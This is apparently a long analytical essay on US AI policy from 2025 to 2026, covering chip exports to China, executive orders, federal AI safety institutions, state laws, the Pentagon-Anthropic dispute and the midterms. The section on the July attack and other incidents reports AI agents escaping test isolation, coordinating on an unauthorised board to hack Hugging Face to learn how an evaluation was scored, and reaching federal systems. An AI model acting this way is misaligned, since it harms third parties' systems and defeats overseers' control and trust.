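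These forecasts looked right until the summer of 2025. By December they were wrong about the most important question, whether China could buy powerful American chips. They were more accurate about smuggling and about Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad. Brookings had named both as gaps that a new administration might try to close, and Trump's officials eventually acted on them.

The analysts reasoned much like someone who believes that rivalry with China forces one policy on chip exports. They looked at China, the trend across two presidencies and the China hawks Trump was appointing, and concluded that policy would continue in the same direction. Their information was accurate, but it didn't determine what Trump would do.

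### Why one president changed course

American policy changed between April and December 2025, although the president and the rival stayed the same. One explanation is Chinese retaliation. In April China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need for magnets, and some factories abroad had to stop production. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the administration had allowed H20 sales as part of a deal over magnets. A similar exchange took place in the autumn. On 30 September the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met, both sides suspended their new measures, with the American suspension running from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

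If China's retaliation forced Trump to allow chip sales, as a determinist could say, then rivalry pushed American policy towards selling chips after six years of pushing it towards refusing them. A pressure that can work in either direction can't guarantee that every leader ends up with the same policy. Trump had also helped to bring the pressure on himself, since China announced its April restrictions two days after he announced large new tariffs. A president who had left tariffs alone might not have needed a deal over magnets.

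Lobbying also seems to have mattered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump repeatedly and argued that export bans gave the Chinese market to Huawei. Trump later said that he had asked for 20% of the H20 revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers persuaded Trump not to discuss Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, when he met Xi in October. About five weeks later, Trump decided to allow exports of the H200. These accounts suggest that the outcome depended partly on who had the president's attention.

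Private interests may have played a part in the Gulf agreements. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that, shortly before the chip agreement, an investment firm led by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs G42, had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a Trump family company. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

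A President Harris would probably not have approved exports of the H200 to China. Biden's administration, in which she was vice-president, had barred chips with a third of its performance score, and Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, criticised Trump's decision to allow them. Chinese retaliation or a slump in Nvidia's sales might have changed her mind too. Still, this is one of the clearer cases of a leader changing AI policy, at least in rules and licences.

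### The Nvidia hearings

Trump's own party is also divided over chip exports. In February 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees joined a bipartisan letter asking for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). In April a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill with the same aim, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). Brian Mast, who published the H200 licence totals that embarrassed the administration, in November, is also a Republican.

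By then Congress was also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of chips from Nvidia. Lawmakers wanted to know whether some of the chips had gone to China and whether an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive had affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed. Huang stepped down as chief executive in November but had returned by early December, when Congress questioned him. He said Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. But after 11 hours of questions in the House, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

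Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told House members the next day that he had not been in charge of compliance with the controls, although Huang had said Teter was. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) quotes criticism of Nvidia's controls from both Mast and Gregory Meeks, the Democrat expected to succeed Mast as chairman in January.

At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, agreed with the aim but blamed the Trump administration for approving sales.

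Mast and Scott belong to the same party as Trump, face the same rival and have access to much of the same intelligence, yet they want roughly the opposite policy on selling chips. Their disagreement with him is better evidence that rivalry with China doesn't force one policy than a comparison of Trump with Biden, who governed at different times. But a committee chairman doesn't have to deal with the car factories that close when China withholds magnets, and he might decide differently if he were president.

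### Computing power, Huawei's output and the gap in models

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power are rough. In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the capacity of known AI supercomputers was in China and about 75% in the United States, but its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. It later estimated that five American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves at most 29% for Chinese companies. Their real share must be well below that, because the remainder also includes smaller American companies and owners in Europe and the Gulf. Shares based on ownership also leave out the chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries.

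Nobody outside Huawei knows how many AI chips it makes. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000, partly because it thought Huawei had a large stock of parts made earlier by TSMC. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's total output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

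The score of Huawei's main chip, the 910C, is about 79% of the H200's, so the 600,000 that Huawei planned to make in a year would match some 475,000 H200s. If most of the approved chips were H200s, Trump's officials licensed nearly twice that much computing power in six months.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October covered all of Nvidia's licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters had reported for an H200, that would be around 90,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. Trump's decision therefore had some effect on China's computing power, but much less than the licences would suggest.

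The gap between the two countries' best models has been fairly stable. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford University's AI Index, however, reported a shrinking gap on a website where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But people who judge short answers may not notice a difference that would be obvious in a week of programming.

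Both comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the true gap may be larger. American developers have also accused Chinese ones of training on the output of American models. If that is common, Chinese companies may be keeping up partly by copying, and the gap would be a less reliable measure of what they could do alone.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tight controls, says that Chinese models' share of the text AI models process worldwide rose from about 1% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Such figures are hard to check because no one has access to every company's systems. Many Chinese models are free to download, so they can gain users without being the most capable.

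### Did the controls slow China or help it?

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less, and he mentioned the shortage of computing power. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called controls on chips and chipmaking equipment one of the most powerful tools America has in this competition. FDD Action identifies three obstacles for China: high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins memory to processor, and the manufacture of the processors. It thinks Congress can do most about processor manufacturing.

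Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals but have clearly accelerated Beijing's push for self-reliance. Before 2022 Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei's processors, because Nvidia's were better and their engineers already knew Nvidia's software. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, they had to help Huawei improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

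The two arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different periods. The controls could have left Chinese developers short of chips in the 2020s and still give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Beijing had been paying for such an industry since at least 2014, so the controls did not create its ambition, and it is hard to say how much they sped up the industry's growth. But China did not go back to depending on American chips when Trump offered the H200, and that dependence is harder for an American president to restore than a ban is to lift.

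### Which part of the premise survives

Rivalry with China gave American leaders a common aim. Since 2018, no president or major candidate has been willing to let China take the lead in AI. Trump's officials defended the H200 sales as a way to stay ahead, arguing that if Chinese developers kept using American chips, Nvidia would earn money for research and Huawei would grow more slowly. Biden's officials thought the same chips would mainly help China train better models.

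Who is right depends largely on how soon Huawei could replace the chips that America withholds. If that would take many years, nearly every H200 sold adds to China's computing power, but if Huawei could do it soon, the main effect of refusing to sell is that Nvidia loses a customer. Estimates of Huawei's output for a single year range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, so well-informed people with the same aim can recommend opposite policies, and the policy then depends partly on who is president.

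The rules of November 2026 are some evidence for the determinist view that rivalry will eventually force leaders into line, since Trump reimposed licence requirements for five countries that Biden's rule had covered. But the new rules came eighteen months after he withdrew Biden's, a long delay in an industry where seven months separates the leading countries. They also came only days after the scandal at Nvidia, and they left the case-by-case policy on H200s in place.

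## Whether laws and agencies absorb what a new US president changes

Congress has given presidents unusually wide discretion over exports, so chip sales are a weak test of whether institutions limit a new leader's changes. Federal rules on AI safety and on the government's own use of AI are a better test. Each president since Barack Obama has inherited programmes, officials and laws from the last one.

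### From Obama's reports to Trump's second term

Obama's White House published its main reports on AI in the last months of 2016. They recommended more federal research and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Trump built on this work, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024). According to American Action Forum's *AI Policy in Transition*, his executive order of February 2019 set up the American AI Initiative, which aimed to double federal spending on non-defence AI research within two years. In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, told them to avoid "a precautionary approach" when regulating private AI. A second executive order in December 2020 set principles for the government's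 own use of AI and required agencies to publish lists of the systems they used.

Congress then included Trump's 2019 AI initiative in the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated provisions, but Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, which made the initiative permanent.

Biden left both of Trump's orders in force and added a much larger one, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Like Trump's orders, it promoted research and set rules for the government's own use of AI. It put much more emphasis on civil rights and workers and, unlike Trump's orders, placed duties on private developers.

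Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He later replaced it with Executive Order 14179, which contained little policy beyond the aim of American dominance in AI. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos and the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Revoking Biden's order did not cancel what agencies had already done under it (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, 2025). Many of the tasks it set were reports and guidelines due within a year, and the White House said agencies had completed more than 100 tasks by October 2024.

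| Part of Biden's programme | Before he left office | Under Trump in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Compulsory survey; permanent rule proposed | Duty ended on 20 January |
| AI Safety Institute | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Renamed in June, with altered tasks |
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | OMB memo of March 2024 | New memo in April kept most of them |
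| Terms for buying AI | OMB memo of September 2024 | New memo in April kept most of them |
| Shared computing for academic researchers | Pilot from January 2024 | Kept in the AI Action Plan |
| Advice on AI and discrimination in hiring | Published by the Labor Department | Taken off government websites |

### The duty to report large training runs

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the finished model from theft, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a system do harm.

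Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The requirement covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a model in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

The department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter, and one that fell below the thresholds would have to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop. According to the law firm WSGR, the department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office,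 and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as only a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. When Biden signed it, the threshold was reportedly higher than the computing power used to train any model in use. By May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, one analysis had found a single model above it, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The government therefore lost its right to these reports about a month before the release of the first model known to exceed the threshold. Officials had already learned something about models still in development, because the survey also covered plans.

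Institutions absorbed almost none of this change. The change also passes the tests for a leader effect better than most AI policies do. Trump promised in 2023 to cancel the order "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*, and the Republican platform repeated the promise. Brookings expected Harris to keep the order as a guiding document, and predicted that ending the reporting duty would be the most significant effect of revoking it. How much safety the country lost is harder to judge, because the companies' answers were confidential and outsiders don't know whether officials ever acted on one.

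### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, without asking Congress for a law. After the 2024 election the institute looked likely to close. The Washington Examiner reported that Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM had asked congressional leaders to make it permanent. Congress did not, but Trump's officials kept it.

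In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". But CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resist "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

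Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The first view fits the list of tasks better on the testing of dangerous capabilities, which was the main reason developers dealt with the institute. Carvao's view fits the new tasks and CAISI's best-known report of 2025, a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

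The institute's survival is weak evidence that laws and agencies absorb what a new president changes, because no law prevented Lutnick from closing it. He probably kept it because it was useful. Developers wanted one office in Washington to deal with, and the administration wanted to know what Chinese models could do.

Congress has still not passed a law establishing the federal AI security center. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November officials had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff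 at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Because no law fixes the center's duties or its place in the Commerce Department, officials can change both by instruction.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The premise that laws and agencies absorb a new president's changes holds up best for the rules on agencies' own use of AI, such as to assess benefit claims or predict which prisoners will reoffend. The Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's two memos on this in April 2025, as Trump's order required. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, compared the main memo with its predecessor. Both memos identify the uses that matter most for people's rights or safety. Unless an agency obtains a waiver, both forbid it to run such a system until it has put protections in place, including testing, an assessment of the system's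 likely effects, independent review and human oversight. Both also require a public list of systems and a chief AI officer in each agency. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024.

Trump's memo merged two of Biden's categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one called "high-impact". An analyst quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought agencies would find one category easier to apply. Some of the changes matter more to the people affected. Agencies no longer have to tell people that AI played a part in a decision about them, and the general right to opt out has gone. People can still appeal, but someone who doesn't know that a computer flagged her claim as fraudulent will struggle to say what went wrong. Biden's memo also told agencies to reduce unfair disparities between groups, whereas Trump's covers only discrimination that is already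 unlawful.

Part of the continuity comes from law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires most agencies to list the systems they use. Trump could rewrite the guidance but couldn't simply abolish it. The two parties also agreed on much. Trump himself had started the lists in 2020, and his order that year already called for lawful, accurate and reliable AI, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. The provisions he dropped in 2025, on notice and equity, were ones the parties disagreed on and the laws had left to OMB's discretion.

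Agencies also resist presidents less deliberately, by failing to carry out orders. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites a study that could confirm agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI orders and laws. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish a list of their AI systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, made 35 recommendations on these duties in December 2023, and agencies had carried out four by July 2025 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Biden's deadline for safeguards was December 2024, and Trump's memo moved it to April 2026. If an agency had never applied the old safeguards, replacing them made little difference.

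### Why orders are easy to reverse

An executive order is an instruction from a president to officials. The next president can withdraw it with a signature and doesn't have to give a reason. A regulation takes longer to withdraw, because an agency normally has to publish its proposal, consider comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. To repeal a statute, a president needs majorities in both houses of Congress and usually 60 of the 100 senators, since 41 senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. Tsebelis's theory predicts this pattern.

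GAO's survey of the AI requirements on federal agencies in July 2025 found 94 requirements in five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB documents. Congress had passed two of the statutes in Trump's first term and three under Biden, and all five were still in force. But of the six orders, two dated from Trump's first term, four from his second and none from Biden's term. The survey covered only continuing duties, so it left out work that agencies had already finished. Still, very little of what Biden had ordered on his own authority was binding six months after he left.

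A regulation only partly protects a policy from a new president, whose officials can stop enforcing it without repealing it. Biden's officials finished their worldwide rule on chip exports, but Trump's officials stopped enforcing it. A year later, the rule was still legally in effect because nobody had properly repealed it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If the reporting rule for developers had been finished in time, it might also have remained legally in effect while no one collected the reports.

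Congress left most of these questions unsettled. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in defence or spending bills. None gave an agency broad power to regulate AI. Biden therefore relied on executive orders, which meant his successor could undo more than a year of work in a day. The difficulty of passing laws made the choice of president matter more for AI policy.

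### What the states did

State legislatures were already working on AI before the 2024 election. Colorado passed a law on AI and consumer protection in May 2024. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their largest models before release and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. By late April 2025, lawmakers in at least 48 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills that mentioned AI.

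Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

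New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

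Trump's officials wanted to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of the budget bill, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then acted without Congress, and on 11 December he signed *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 2025), which described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law overriding any that conflicted with the order. The federal law was to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). An early version of the order had also criticised California's law, but the signed one criticised only Colorado's. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and in November 2026 New York was registering developers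 under a law that Hochul had signed after Trump's order.

Some of this supports the institutions premise. Trump removed a safeguard, and within a year a state had replaced it with something similar. Most leading American developers are based in California, and they don't write a separate safety framework for each state, so a few state laws can cover much of what a federal law would. The Senate vote also shows that a president whose party controls Congress can still fail to get what he wants.

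Biden's reporting duty gave federal officials confidential details about training runs and security, which are most useful to people who can act on intelligence about foreign spies. The state laws that replaced it give the public more to read and state lawyers more to enforce, and the audits in Illinois go beyond anything Biden required. These laws are also statutes, so the next president can't cancel them on the first day.

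It is less clear that the election caused this new path. California's legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 while Biden's order was in force. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* attributes the states' activity to Washington's failure to legislate, which began well before Trump's return. States would probably have passed some laws under Harris too. The election more clearly led to eleven months in which no American law of this kind applied to frontier developers, and to a federal government that attacked state rules instead of writing its own.

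### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the hardest case for the premise that laws and agencies absorb what a new president changes. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company out of military systems, including those that other contractors build. The US government had previously excluded companies such as Huawei and the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because of their links to foreign governments. Anthropic is American, and the dispute was about its terms of sale.

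The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic, and courts ruled differently on each. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

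That reasoning could apply to nearly any developer, since they all train and update their own models. If the ruling survives, future presidents, whatever their views on AI, will be able to put strong pressure on companies that want government business.

Another administration might well have had the same argument with Anthropic, because military buyers dislike letting a supplier decide how they use what they have bought. Biden's Pentagon did not ban autonomous weapons either. Its policy, updated in January 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders wide discretion. But in October 2024 Biden's White House also issued a list of forbidden military and intelligence uses of AI, so a Harris administration would have started closer to a deal. If talks had failed, it could have let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI or Google. Labelling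 the company a security risk looks much more particular to the people in office, especially since one court found that they were punishing it for what it had said. Nobody campaigned on the question in 2024, though, so this judgement rests on the character and habits of those involved rather than on what the candidates promised.

Anthropic's experience also shows how much a president can do to one developer without a general rule binding all developers. Trump's June 2026 order asked companies to give the government 30 days to examine advanced models before wider release. The process was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Yet his administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's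 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Biden and Trump both relied on broad powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make every large developer report its tests, and Trump's Pentagon used procurement law to exclude one of those developers. Existing laws can therefore enable a new president as well as restrain one, since some grant powers that earlier presidents hadn't thought to use.

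## How the 2026 incidents and midterm elections moved US policy

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration opposed most regulation of AI. By the summer, its officials were examining frontier models before release and deciding which customers could use some of them. A change of leader can't explain the shift, because Trump was president and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress throughout. The administration may have been responding to events, or politicians may have acted because they feared the midterm elections in November.

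### Reviewing models before release

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in officials' attitudes to this announcement. For months before, they had dismissed national security worries about AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that in May CAISI, the federal testing centre, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House was also considering formally vetting models before release, according to *U.S. government steps up AI oversight with new testing agreements* (RTTNews).

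Under a draft order that Politico published on 22 May, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access to each advanced model. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June reduced the period to a month.

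*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out how the voluntary review works. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. Because the review covers only hacking, it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Biden's reporting rule was compulsory and also covered large biological models.

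The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but officials could still restrict models using other powers. About ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 approved customers. The government lifted its remaining restrictions on Anthropic's models at the end of June.

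The security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) carries a CNBC report in which one person familiar with Gold Eagle said that companies would need the government's explicit approval for the partners they gave early access to new models. A White House official replied that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". On the day that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, Sacks objected that America would lose the AI race this way. If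 the administration had based its policy on rivalry with China, it would probably have listened to him.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House would share details of the review only with selected companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. That description seems fair because, although a developer can refuse to take part, it has seen the government force a competitor's products off the market for weeks.

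### The July attack and other incidents

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

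The attack can't have caused the government's decision to review models before release, because Trump had already signed that order in June. It could have influenced what he did in the autumn, as could several smaller incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September the trade publication Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

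Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, reacted by pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards and audits (ARI, 2026). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

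### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for artificial intelligence, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, adds that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The same day, Trump signed a separate accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which contained all the promises about safety.

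Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice-President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

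On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders commissioned a study of AI risks and began planning a system for companies to report incidents. They warned that they would not tolerate late reports but discussed no new laws or rules.

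The accord's first deadlines were set on 3 December, a month after the midterms. Each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there are also no penalties for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover.

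| Step in 2026 | What it requires of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Up to 30 days' government access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Commerce Department directive, June | Anthropic had to stop foreign nationals using two models | Binding until officials lifted it |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI sold only to approved customers | A request, which OpenAI followed |
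| Order of 29 September | Nothing | Binding on agencies' choice of words |
| Accord of 29 September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Deadlines of 3 December | An outside auditor hired by 31 December | Voluntary |

The administration's most forceful act of the year came in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and its response to the attack relied on voluntary measures. A company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by choosing a lenient one on 30 December. Illinois law goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

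### The midterms

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Their House total of at least 258 seats is 43 more than they won in 2024.

AI companies and their investors had put a lot of money into the midterm campaign, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wanted light national rules in place of state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta committed about $65 million to state races. These early commitments total about $210 million, about 2% of the $10.8 billion that the research company AdImpact expected campaigns to spend on advertising over the whole cycle.

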